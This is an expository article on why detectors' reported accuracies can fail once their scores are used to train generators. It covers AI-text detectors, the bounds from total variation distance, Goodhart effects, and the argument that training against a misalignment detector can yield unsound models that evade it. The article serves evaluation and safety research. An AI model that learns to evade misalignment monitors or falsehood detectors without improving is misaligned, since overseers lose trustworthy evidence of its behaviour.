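# Validity of detector accuracy when detector scores are used to train generators

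## What a reported detection accuracy claims

A detector is a model or rule that scores how likely an output is to be generated, false or otherwise unwanted. The output may be an essay, a photograph, a voice recording or a chatbot's answer, and the model that produced it is the generator. Ozaman (2026) notes in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* that detectors of AI-written text are already part of academic-integrity checks. A detector's makers usually publish its accuracy, which they measure by running it on items whose origin they know and counting how often it classifies them correctly.

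Developers can also use the detector's scores to train a generator to produce outputs that score lower. These outputs differ from those in the detector's test, so the published accuracy may not hold for them, even if it was correct when the makers measured it.

### From a score to an accuracy

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual detection procedure in *RAID*, a benchmark of more than six million machine-written texts. The detector reads a passage and returns a single number, its score. If the score reaches a threshold the tester has chosen, the passage counts as machine-written.

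Two rates describe how good the verdicts are. The true positive rate is the share of generated items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. Each rate covers only one kind of item, so changing the proportion of generated items does not by itself change either rate.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does depend on that proportion. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write it as a weighted mean:

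accuracy = p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false positive rate)

where p is the share of generated items in the test. In their example only 1% of the items are of the kind to be found, and a rule that never flags anything reaches an accuracy of 0.990. Balanced accuracy removes the weights. It is the mean of the share of generated items flagged and the share of genuine items passed, and it gives the same useless rule 0.5, which is chance.

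The AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen generated item scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means chance. Because the AUROC measures only order, a detector can have an excellent AUROC and a badly placed threshold. Ozaman trained mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model, to tell human-written from machine-written Kazakh. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.998 but still flagged 7.6% of the human passages at its default threshold.

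### What a single figure leaves out

A detection accuracy measures how well one detector, at one threshold, distinguishes genuine items from one source from the output of one generator. Changing any of these can change the accuracy a great deal.

A detector's reported accuracy depends partly on the threshold at which it flags a text. The detectors that Dugan and colleagues tested could match the accuracies in widely shared reports, but only with similarly high false positive rates. *Who Writes What* (2025) gives the false positive rates of several detectors on the RAID texts at four thresholds. Fast-DetectGPT, which scores a passage by the probabilities that a language model gives its words, flags 47.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.25 and 1.7% at 0.95. Many researchers therefore set the threshold so that the detector flags a fixed share of human texts, often 5% or 1%, and report the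 true positive rate at that threshold. Because of sampling error, the actual false positive rate may still differ from the chosen one. Ozaman set a 1% threshold on 391 human passages and calculates that the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%.

Reported accuracy depends just as much on the human-written test items. TMR RoBERTa, a public detector trained on English, flagged 81.4% of the human Kazakh passages in the same study. In a final audit of 52 of those passages, the author, a native speaker, judged only 33 valid; most of the others were broken or cut short, or read like translations. Invalid passages don't explain the result, since TMR flagged 28 of the 33 valid ones. Fakespot, another English-trained detector, flagged 21.3% of human news passages, 33.3% of student reports and essays, and 87.6% of human passages cut to their first 50 words.

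Detection accuracy also depends on the generator. With thresholds set to flag 5% of human texts, the commercial detector GPTZero caught 99.4% of ChatGPT's texts in tests by Dugan and colleagues, but only 24.8% of those from MPT, an open model without chat training. Changing the settings of a single generator could also matter, as a penalty on repeated words lowered detection by up to 38 percentage points. The generators in that study are now old, but the dependence persists. With its threshold calibrated to flag 1% of human texts, Ozaman's mDeBERTa detector caught only 47.1% of passages from KazLLM, a Kazakh-built model whose texts it had not seen in training. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports near state-of-the-art accuracy when training and test texts come from the same collection, and a substantial fall when the subject area or the generator changes.

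The company Workado advertised its text detector as more than 98 percent accurate and, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), made that claim for all types of AI-generated text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cited independent testing that put the accuracy on general-purpose content at 53 percent, and alleged that the underlying model had been trained only for academic writing. The FTC's final order forbids Workado from making such claims unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. That timing matters because a generator can change between the measurement and the advertisement.

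### The loop

According to the FTC, Workado's detector was used on kinds of text that its training had not covered. Training a generator on a detector's scores also produces a mismatch between the text the detector was trained on and the text it is given, but here the detector's own scores help cause it.

1. The makers test the detector on outputs of a first generator, G0, and publish its accuracy.
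2. Developers use the detector's scores to train the next generator, G1. Outputs that look genuine to the detector earn a higher reward, and training makes such outputs more common.
3. G1 replaces G0.
4. People go on quoting the accuracy from step 1.

A detector used in step 2 is called a reward detector. *MAGA-Bench* (2026) describes a real case, in which a detector supplied the reward for reinforcement learning of text generators in order to build a benchmark for detectors. Developers may use a reward detector without intending to fool anyone. For example, they may use a detector of false statements to train a generator to make fewer of them. They would hope to see the detector's scores fall, but the scores would also fall if G1 had learned to make kinds of false statements that the detector misses.

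The figure from step 1 can still be correct for G0, but in step 4 a reader mistakenly applies it to G1.

### Four claims under one word

Suppose that after the loop someone says "the detector is 95% accurate". The sentence has at least four possible meanings.

A reported accuracy may refer to the old result on G0. If the original test was sound, that result stays true even after G1 arrives, and it is still useful for judging texts by G0, such as an essay written last year. For texts by G1, it is at best a guess.

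A reported accuracy may instead describe how well the frozen detector, with the same threshold, classifies G1's outputs. A school or platform gets this accuracy if it leaves its detector unchanged. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for evaluating text detectors, sets the threshold during calibration and reuses it on altered texts, because adjusting it on those texts would measure a different detector from the one in service.

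A third possibility is the accuracy of a refit detector, which a tester trains afresh on outputs of G1. Statisticians call this procedure a classifier two-sample test. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) reviews it among ways to evaluate generative adversarial networks (GANs), systems that train a generator and a detector together. The tester labels equal numbers of genuine and generated items by origin, splits them randomly into two parts, trains a new classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the other. If genuine and generated items follow the same distribution, that accuracy should stay near one half. Accuracy reliably above that level shows that the distributions differ. Accuracy near one half is weaker evidence that they match, since a better classifier or more data might still find a difference.

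Finally, the speaker may mean the best result that any detector could get on G1. This limit depends only on how much G1's outputs overlap with genuine items. Testing a refit detector can show only that the limit is at least as high as that detector's performance, allowing for sampling error.

These results can differ widely. A frozen detector may miss nearly everything G1 produces while a refit detector easily separates the same outputs from genuine ones. In that case, training has removed the features that the frozen detector relied on but left others in place. A reader who saw only the frozen detector's result might conclude that G1 writes like a person, or might believe from the refit detector's result alone that the installed detector still works.

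### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a detector flags 95% of generated texts and 1% of human texts, and 10% of all texts are generated. Developers then train a new generator on the detector's scores, and the detector flags only 40% of the new generator's texts. The human texts, the detector and the threshold don't change, so the false positive rate remains 1%. Generated texts still make up 10% of the total, or 1,000 out of every 10,000.

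| | Before training (G0) | After training (G1) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated texts flagged | 950 | 400 |
| Generated texts passed | 50 | 600 |
| Human texts flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Human texts passed | 8,910 | 8,910 |
| Share of flagged texts that are generated | 91% | 82% |
| Share of passed texts that are generated | 0.6% | 6.3% |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 93.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.970 | 0.695 |

A teacher who investigates only the flagged texts would notice little, since about four in five are still generated. But the number of generated texts that pass has risen from 50 to 600. Plain accuracy drops by only 5.5 points, because nine texts in ten are human and the verdicts on those have not changed. Even a rule that passed every text would score 90%. Balanced accuracy drops far more, because it gives the human and generated classes equal weight.

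The total number of flags falls from 1,040 to 490, although the actual share of generated texts is still 10%. An administrator could mistake this for a fall in use of the generator. Correcting for the detector's errors with the published rates does not help. With 4.9% of texts flagged, a supposed true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the estimated share of generated texts is (0.049 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or about 4.1%.

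The table doesn't show whether the new generator's texts still tend to score higher than human ones. If they do, a lower threshold would catch more of them but also lead to more false accusations. If the two sets of scores now overlap completely, changing the threshold won't help. To find out, the tester needs the scores themselves or the AUROC on G1.

The shares in the table also depend on the assumption that 10% of texts are generated. If only 1% were, the generated share of flagged texts would be about 49% before training and 29% after it, with the same detector rates. Real detectors can do much worse. Ozaman calculates that if 5% of Kazakh submissions were machine-written, 93% of those Fakespot flagged would be the work of honest writers.

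### When human writing changes too

In the example, the false positive rate stays at 1% because the human texts stay the same. But people may also change how they write, which can change the rate.

ROC analysis plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, warned against expecting ROC results to hold when the mix of items changes, for instance when a class contains subgroups that grow at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, replied that in many fields the true and false positive rates stay the same. In their example, when an infection spreads, more people have the symptoms, but "barring a mutation of the organism", the symptoms occur in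 the same proportions as before.

Training on a detector's scores is a mutation of that kind on the generated side, so there is no reason to assume the old true positive rate still holds. The training does not directly affect human writers. But Fawcett and Flach concede that a false positive rate can shift even when no individual behaves differently. In mobile phone fraud detection, legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and the false positive rate can change if the balance among these groups does.

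False positive rates also vary among kinds of human text. At its default threshold, Ozaman's mDeBERTa detector flagged 4.2% of human passages from educational sites and 10.3% of those from the general web. If a service's users moved from the first kind of writing to the second, its false positive rate could more than double without any change to the generator. Changes in writing habits could also shift the rate, but the direction is uncertain. Some people may pick up phrasing from the generated text they read, or have a chatbot polish their drafts, while others may write less smoothly for fear of being accused of using AI.

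Even a small rise in the false positive rate would make the detector's flags much less reliable. If the rate in the invented example rose from 1% to 3% after training, the detector would flag 270 human texts instead of 90, and the share of flagged texts that are generated would fall from 82% to about 60%. The share of passed texts that are generated would barely change, rising from 6.3% to 6.4%.

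Measuring a detector's current false positive rate requires recent texts that are certainly human, and these are hard to find. Ozaman accepted only passages that existed before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, because the date is good evidence of human authorship. The false positive rates in that study are therefore for writing from before the release. Testing a detector on newer human writing requires some other way to establish authorship.

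## The detector in use and the best possible detector

Overlap between generated and genuine items limits the accuracy of every detector. We can quantify this limit using p(x), the probability that a genuine item is x, and q(x), the probability that a generated item is x. The distribution p describes one population, such as essays by first-year students at one university, and q describes one generator with fixed settings. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, stresses that human writing has no single distribution, so the limit for one population and one generator may not hold for another pair.

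### The best possible detector

Suppose that a test contains equal numbers of genuine and generated items, and that someone knows p and q exactly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item x is genuine is

p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The best possible detector uses this probability as its score. It passes x if the score is above one half, meaning that x is more common among genuine items than among generated ones, and flags x if the score is below one half. At exactly one half, both verdicts are equally good. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, give the same formula for the ideal discriminator of a GAN and note that computing it is infeasible, so real detectors can only approximate it.

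Even the ideal detector makes mistakes if some items could come from either source. Schnell adds them up. At each x the detector is wrong about the less likely source, so x contributes half of the smaller of p(x) and q(x) to the error rate. The sum of the smaller values over all x is the overlap between the two distributions, and 1 minus the overlap is the total variation distance, or TV. The lowest possible error rate is therefore (1 − TV)/2, which gives

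best balanced accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0, they are identical and no detector can do better than a coin toss. A detector can be error-free only if TV is 1, meaning that no item from one source could have come from the other.

### An example with four kinds of output

Suppose outputs come in four kinds, A, B, C and D. Among genuine items, 40% are A, 40% are B, 10% are C and 10% are D. The first generator, G0, makes 10% A, 10% B, 40% C and 40% D. A detector that flags C and D catches 80% of G0's outputs and wrongly flags 20% of genuine items, so its balanced accuracy is 0.8. For a finite list of kinds, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Each difference is 0.3, so TV is 0.6, and the best possible balanced accuracy is also 0.8.

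Developers now freeze this detector and train a new generator on its scores. The table gives three generators that might result.

| | A | B | C | D | Frozen detector | TV | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine items | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | | |
| G0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| G1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Perfect copy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
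| Only A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

G1 makes C and D as often as they occur among genuine items, but it makes A twice as often and never makes B. The frozen detector flags 20% of genuine items and 20% of G1's outputs, for a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A new detector that flags only A would catch 80% of G1's outputs and wrongly flag 40% of genuine items, for a balanced accuracy of 0.7. The frozen detector treats A and B alike, so training on its scores did not penalize G1 for making A in place of B.

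The frozen detector also scores 0.5 against a generator that perfectly copies the genuine shares, and no other detector could do better. A tester who has only the frozen detector's result cannot tell this generator from G1.

Training on the scores has lowered the frozen detector's balanced accuracy from 0.8 to 0.4 without bringing the generator any closer to genuine output. The generator that makes only A has a TV of 0.6 from the genuine items, the same as G0 had.

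### What a test result proves about the distance

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines TV as the largest absolute difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of outputs. The items that a detector flags are one such set. Generated items fall into it at the true positive rate and genuine items at the false positive rate, so the gap between the two rates cannot be larger than TV:

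TV ≥ |true positive rate − false positive rate| = |2 × balanced accuracy − 1|

Any detector's result therefore gives a lower bound on the distance, if the tester allows for sampling error and uses items that were not used to build or choose the detector. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 95% of generated texts and 1% of human texts before training, so TV was at least 0.94. After training, it flagged only 40% of generated texts, so TV was at least 0.39. The lower bound fell, but the distance itself may have shrunk, stayed the same or grown.

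At a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the lower bound on total variation distance (TV) is zero. TV is never negative, so that bound holds for every pair of distributions, and a detector that performs at chance is no evidence that the generator's output is close to genuine output.

A balanced accuracy below 0.5 is more informative than one of exactly 0.5. If the two distributions were identical, every detector would flag genuine and generated items at the same rate, apart from sampling error. A balanced accuracy of 0.4 means that the detector flags genuine items more often than generated ones, so the distributions must differ. Reversing every verdict would give 0.6, so the TV is at least 0.2. For the generator that makes only A, the true TV is 0.6, so the reversed detector is still well short of the best possible.

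The size of the test determines how far below one half a score must fall to be good evidence that genuine and generated items differ. With 1,000 items of each kind, the balanced accuracy of a detector that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.011, so a score of 0.4 is overwhelming evidence of a difference. With 50 items of each kind, the standard deviation is 0.05, and a score of 0.4 could be due to chance. Swapped labels would also produce a score below one half. A tester can rule that out by running the same code on outputs of G0, where the detector should still do well.

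A detector scores below chance when generated text contains fewer of the features it flags than human writing does. This does not show that the generator has become better than people at writing like people. For a school that keeps using the detector, it is worse than a coin toss, because it is now more likely to flag an honest essay than a generated one.

### The limit on the AUROC

Balanced accuracy describes a detector at one threshold. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive a limit that covers all thresholds at once. At any threshold the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by TV at most, and it can never exceed 1. Averaging the highest permitted true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

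AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text is 0.1, a detector's AUROC cannot exceed 0.595, and with a TV of 0.5 it cannot exceed 0.875. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that plagiarism checks need far more separation than that. Catching 90% of generated essays while flagging 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The best detector usually falls short of this limit. Sadasivan and colleagues show that it can be reached exactly, but only by constructing a special generator for a given human distribution. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, state more broadly that for any pair of distributions, a detector attains the limit by comparing each text's probability under the two. This is true of the limit on balanced accuracy, which concerns one threshold, but not of the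 limit on AUROC. In the four-kinds example, the formula allows an AUROC of 0.92 against G0, while the best detector reaches only 0.80. In general, the best possible AUROC lies between 1/2 + TV/2 and 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Turned round, the formula gives a lower bound on the distance from a measured AUROC:

TV ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

If the AUROC is below 0.5, the tester first subtracts it from 1, which is the same as reversing the scores. One detector that Sadasivan and colleagues tested fell to an AUROC of 0.252 on paraphrased text. Ignoring sampling error, that still implies a TV of at least 0.29.

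Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to get harder because better language models should bring TV down, but their evidence is suggestive at most. In an artificial language where they could calculate TV exactly, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. For real text, they had to simplify, so they sorted all word fragments into five groups and replaced each fragment with its group. They then compared the resulting sequences for web pages and for GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. The estimated distance fell as the models grew. But because grouping can hide differences without creating any, they were estimating only a lower bound on TV, and the larger models may have differed from human text in ways that the five groups did not preserve.

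### More samples and longer texts

Chakraborty and colleagues object that detection can still work when the TV for one text is small, because a tester may have many texts from the same source, such as all the posts of one social media account. If the texts are independent, the TV between collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, unless the two distributions are identical. In their theorem, the number of texts required grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV for one text quadruples that number.

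For G1, for example, the best detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.70 when it judges one item, 0.82 when it judges two independent items from the same source, and 0.89 when it judges three. A single item of kind B is enough to show that the source isn't G1, because G1 never makes one.

More text raises the best possible accuracy, but it does not help the frozen detector, which flags 20% of G1's outputs and 20% of genuine items. The number of flags in a collection therefore has the same distribution for both sources, however large the collection, so a user who only counts an old detector's flags may see no improvement.

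Chakraborty and colleagues found that the AUROC of a simple classifier on GPT-2 text rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two from the same source. Paraphrasing the generated text lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, though it still did better on longer texts. These generators are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the mathematics does not depend on the model.

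The assumption of independent texts is harder to defend. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that sentences within a document depend on one another, that a teacher cannot ask a student for many essays on one assignment, and that people may edit some of a bot's posts. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem for dependent text, which requires more samples when the dependence is stronger. If each new passage merely repeats the first, extra passages add nothing. Schnell sees no contradiction between the two positions, since Sadasivan and colleagues consider distributions that move closer together, while Chakraborty and colleagues consider how much evidence a tester collects. Adding to a text cannot reduce the best possible detector's accuracy, but it may not improve it.

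### Refitting as a statistical test

A tester who does not know p and q can still learn something about them by applying the classifier two-sample test to a refit detector (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016, *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*). The tester measures the detector's accuracy on items held back from its training, calculates how likely an accuracy at least that high would be if p and q were identical, and rejects that hypothesis if the probability is small enough.

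Under that hypothesis, each verdict has a 50% chance of being correct. The accuracy then varies around one half with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), where n is the number of test items. With 1,000 test items, an accuracy above about 0.526 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

The test can easily miss a real difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for its power, the probability that it detects a difference when there is one:

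power ≈ Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

Here ε is the amount by which the classifier's true accuracy exceeds one half, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a test with a 5% false alarm rate. If the classifier's true accuracy is 0.52, a test on 1,000 items detects the difference about 35% of the time, and a test on 10,000 items detects it 99% of the time.

Using more items for training may improve the classifier but leaves fewer for the test. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers the method unsuitable for small data sets for this reason, and adds that counting right and wrong verdicts discards information, which weakens the test. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) describes a variant that gets its comparison figures from the data. The tester shuffles the labels many times, trains a classifier on each shuffled version, and checks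 whether the classifier trained on the true labels is clearly more accurate than the others. The many training runs may need a lot of computation if the detector is large.

The discriminator trained with the generator is a poor substitute for a new classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab warn that it may have overfitted to particular artefacts of the generator, so they withhold genuine items from the generator's training and train a new discriminator on them. Later work on independent critics developed this idea further.

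### When a refit detector fails

Even if the new classifier does no better than chance, the generator's output may still differ from genuine output. The simplest explanation would be that the test was too small to detect the difference, but a larger test would not remove every doubt.

The type of classifier also limits what the test can find. *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs with Divergences Proposed for Training* (Im, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes the classifier test as a distance restricted to the chosen family of classifiers. In the four-kinds example, if every classifier in the family had to treat A and B alike, none could separate G1 from genuine items, even with unlimited data.

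Arora and colleagues studied this limit for neural networks. They defined a "neural net distance", the largest difference in average score that any network of a given size can produce between two distributions. With enough samples, the measured difference is reliable for all such networks at once. The number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the network's number of parameters (adjustable values). But the neural net distance can be close to zero even when the two distributions are far apart.

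The same reliability explains why. Suppose a generator only returns items from a fixed, large enough sample of genuine items. Every network of the given size gives the sample nearly the same average score as the whole genuine distribution, so none can distinguish the generator from the real source. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) gives the number of stored items required as roughly N/ε², where N is the number of parameters and ε is the remaining difference in average score. For a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, that is about 100 million items, leaving out constants and logarithms. Such a generator is hardly repetitive by everyday standards, but it still omits nearly everything the genuine source could produce.

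The theorem shows that such a generator exists, but not that training would produce one. In a small experiment, *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) varied the size of the discriminator and found that the variety of the generated images grew almost in proportion before levelling off. That fits the theory, although the experiment covered only one simple design from an early period of image generation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still notes that, although some generator of moderate size can fool every discriminator in a restricted class, the theorem does not settle whether ordinary training finds it or whether it covers the whole range of genuine data.

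Lost variety is especially hard to notice when a detector judges items one at a time, because each item from the memorising generator is genuine. The ideal detector would still recognise the stored items as suspiciously common, but a real one would have to learn which items they are. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) shows that if a measure needs only m outputs to be reliable, it can hardly distinguish a good generator from a stored set of m² of that generator's outputs, because a sample of m from the stored set will often contain no repeats. For example, a sample of 100 from 10,000 stored outputs has no repeats about three times in five.

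Gulrajani and colleagues found that a standard measure of image quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), can favour memorisation. FID compares summary statistics of generated and genuine images, and lower scores are better. On test images, a GAN scored 38.6 and a copy of the training set scored 5.63. A neural network trained to separate generated from genuine images gave the GAN the better score, 12.9 against 14.7 for the copy, because it was trained on enough data to learn the stored images. Looking for repeats among many outputs is a more direct check, and it can reveal memorisation that judging a single output would not.

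Human and machine text may also differ in ways that no practical detector could use. Language models choose their words with pseudorandom numbers, which a computer calculates from a starting value called a seed. John Kirchenbauer and others object that, with a given seed, a model can produce only a tiny share of all possible texts, so its TV from human writing is almost 1. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that exploiting this difference would require the seed or an infeasible amount of computation, and they prove that efficient detectors gain only a negligible advantage from it. The relevant limit in practice is therefore the best result a detector could reach with a realistic amount of computing.

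A failed refit shows only that a classifier of that type, with that much data, detected no difference large enough for the test to register. The evidence is stronger if other types of classifier also fail with more data.

### Outputs that look genuine but never overlap

A refit detector can also identify generated outputs almost perfectly even when people find them convincing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a range of GANs to generate pictures of bedrooms and faces, and ran classifier tests on the raw pixels. The tests separated generated from genuine pictures almost perfectly for every GAN, whether its pictures looked good or bad, because all the generated pictures contained faint checkerboard-like patterns. When the classifiers instead received features from a network trained to recognise objects in natural images, the results distinguished better GANs from worse ones.

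TV does not measure how similar two items look. A generator could reproduce genuine photographs but round every brightness value to an even number. Nobody could see the change, but genuine photographs almost never have only even values, so TV would be close to 1 and a simple rule would detect nearly every output. TV and detection rates could be just as high if the generator's pictures were crude, so a near-perfect refit result is little evidence of how convincing the outputs are.

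Such a result also does not guarantee that the new detector will work outside the test. If people compressed the rounded photographs again before posting them, many brightness values would become odd, and the rule that had worked almost perfectly would fail.

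## Why training on a detector's score can break its accuracy

In the four-kinds example, a generator could bring a frozen detector down to chance while a refit detector still recognised its outputs. The example shows only that this failure is possible. The case for expecting it in practice has four steps:

1. On G0's outputs, the detector's score goes with the label, so unwanted outputs usually score higher than wanted ones.
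2. Training on the score lowers it through whatever changes to the generator are easiest to make.
3. Some of those changes lower an output's score but leave it just as unwanted.
4. After training, a low score is therefore weaker evidence that an output is what the developers wanted.

A test on G0 shows only that a detector's score predicts the label on G0's outputs, though for some detectors this holds for any generator. For example, a program that checks addition by redoing the sum judges every sum correctly, so a generator can pass its check only by adding correctly or avoiding sums. Most detectors instead learn from labelled examples, and they may rely on features that merely correlate with the label in those examples.

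The easiest change for training to make may also be the one the developers hoped for. If a chatbot sometimes gives the correct date and sometimes a wrong one, training only has to make the correct answer more common. The rest of the training matters too. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that a small reward for passing a detector may change little if the main training objective already pushes much harder in one direction or the other.

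Whether training can change the correct label for a generator's text depends on what the detector is for. If the label is "machine-written", it stays correct however the text changes, because a machine still wrote it. Training can at best make the text more like human writing. If the label is "false", training can change it, since the generator may start to make true statements.

Even then, the detector's accuracy can collapse. Suppose G0 makes 1,000 statements, of which 200 are false, and a detector flags 160 of the false statements and none of the true ones. Developers then train the generator on the detector's scores until the detector flags nothing. If training corrects 80 of the flagged statements and only rewords the other 80, 120 false statements remain, including the 40 that the detector missed from the start. The generator has become more truthful, but the detector's true positive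 rate has fallen from 80% to zero, and the share of passed statements that are false has risen from 4.8% to 12%.

If training had corrected all 160, the true positive rate would still be zero, because the detector could never catch the 40 false statements that remain. But only 4% of passed statements would be false, so a low score would be slightly better evidence than before that a statement is true. A low true positive rate on G1 therefore doesn't prove that the generator learned to evade the detector. To find out, a tester has to count the false statements without using the detector.

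### Four Goodhart effects

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and all four can affect detectors.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the measure. Suppose a developer keeps the answers that a falsehood detector scores lowest. Some have low scores because they are accurate, others because the detector happened to err in their favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the size of the effect. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of an answer's apparent advantage that is real is, on average,

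variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of error)

When the variances are equal, half of the apparent advantage is real. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is fairly harmless, since under these assumptions a better score still means better quality on average.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves outputs into a range where the old relationship between score and correctness no longer holds. Suppose longer answers in the detector's training data were more often correct, so the detector learned to give them lower scores, meaning more reliable. Training a generator on those scores might then produce answers far longer than any in the data, padded with invented detail, and the detector might score them as the most reliable.

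Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Careful writers check their facts and also cite sources, so statements with citations are more often true. A generator trained on the score of a detector that relies on this correlation may add citations without getting more facts right.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone who knows the measure and has different aims from the people using it. A company that sells essay-writing software might find out which detector schools use and release the version whose essays it flags least. The other three effects can occur without such an opponent. Gao and colleagues thought the models they studied were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable ones.

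### Selecting with a detector and training on it

A developer can also use a detector to choose among finished models without training on its scores. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) argues that this is much safer. The post is about tests for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, but its reasoning applies to other detectors.

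Suppose 20% of candidate models are sound, and the detector passes 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 180 sound and 80 unsound models pass. If a developer draws candidates at random until one passes, that model is sound with probability 180/260, or about 69%. The developer draws about four candidates on average.

If the developer instead trains one model until it passes, the 69% no longer applies, because the result is not a random draw from the models that pass. MacDermott assumes that each unsound model that fails has parameters very similar to those of an unsound model that passes. Training would then probably make the small change needed to pass, and the chance of a sound model would stay at 20%. MacDermott concedes that this is not a mathematical result, since nobody can be sure which path training will take.

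The post illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence into French, and the first to succeed does speak it. Bob puts up a poster that announces the prize and the sentence, and the first person to read it looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but only Bob gives people a reason and a chance to prepare.

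Selecting models with a detector also has limits. If 1% of candidates are sound, and sound candidates are twice as likely to pass as unsound ones, a candidate that passes has only about a 2% chance of being sound. MacDermott also acknowledges that developers rarely draw candidates at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and usually want the best score they can get.

Picking the candidate with the best score can undo the advantage of selection. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is a blind-spot model, an unsound model that the detector wrongly scores as sound, and that blind-spot models score better than any sound model. A developer who accepts the first model that passes still gets a sound one 69% of the time. But a developer who keeps the best-scoring of 10 candidates has about a 10% chance of picking a blind-spot model. That chance rises to 63% with 100 candidates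 and 99% with 500.

Repeated selection can also fail when developers make new candidates by varying a model that passed. If that model was unsound, its successors may also be unsound and pass. Testing them with the same frozen detector adds little evidence that they are sound, and over many rounds the process becomes more like training on the score. A second detector with the same error rates but independent errors would help much more, because a model that passed both would have a 95% probability of being sound.

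A commenter on MacDermott's post objected that the candidates may not be independent either. Sound models might be easy to make, so that most methods work, or hard to make, so that almost none do. In an extreme version of the example, there is a 20% chance that every candidate is sound and an 80% chance that none is. A developer who keeps drawing candidates will eventually get a pass in either case, so the final model is sound with probability 20%. The number of failures before the pass changes that probability. It is still 69% if the first candidate passes, but less than 3% if the first pass comes at the third attempt. MacDermott replied that testing matters when some ideas work and others do not, and doubted that everything would work even if alignment were easy.

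*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* is a longer reply to MacDermott. It argues that training changes both the share of sound models and the detector's ability to recognise them, and combines the two with Bayes' rule:

odds of sound after a pass = odds of sound before the test × (pass rate of sound models / pass rate of unsound models)

In the example, selection raises the odds that a model is sound from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. Suppose that training on the detector made every model pass but raised the share of sound models to 75%. The detector would be useless as a test, yet the developer would be more likely to get a sound model than with selection. This could happen if the scores steered a model early in training, before it could evade the detector. Training on the scores may also save money, because fewer finished models fail and have to be thrown away.

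The reply shows that neither approach has to win every time, but it doesn't measure which one does. Much depends on how hard the detector is to fool. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise says that training against detectors is likely to be more useful when they are more robust. Experiments with probes, which read a model's internal activations, can test the disagreement directly.

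### How far the generator moves

Researchers often speak of optimisation pressure, meaning how hard a developer pushes on a score. A common measure of it is how far the generator has moved from its starting point, expressed as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ q₁(x) log(q₁(x) / q₀(x))

Here q₀(x) is the probability of output x before training and q₁(x) is its probability afterwards. The KL divergence is zero if the probabilities have not changed and large if formerly rare outputs have become common. Keeping only the best-scoring of n outputs also shifts the distribution, giving a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

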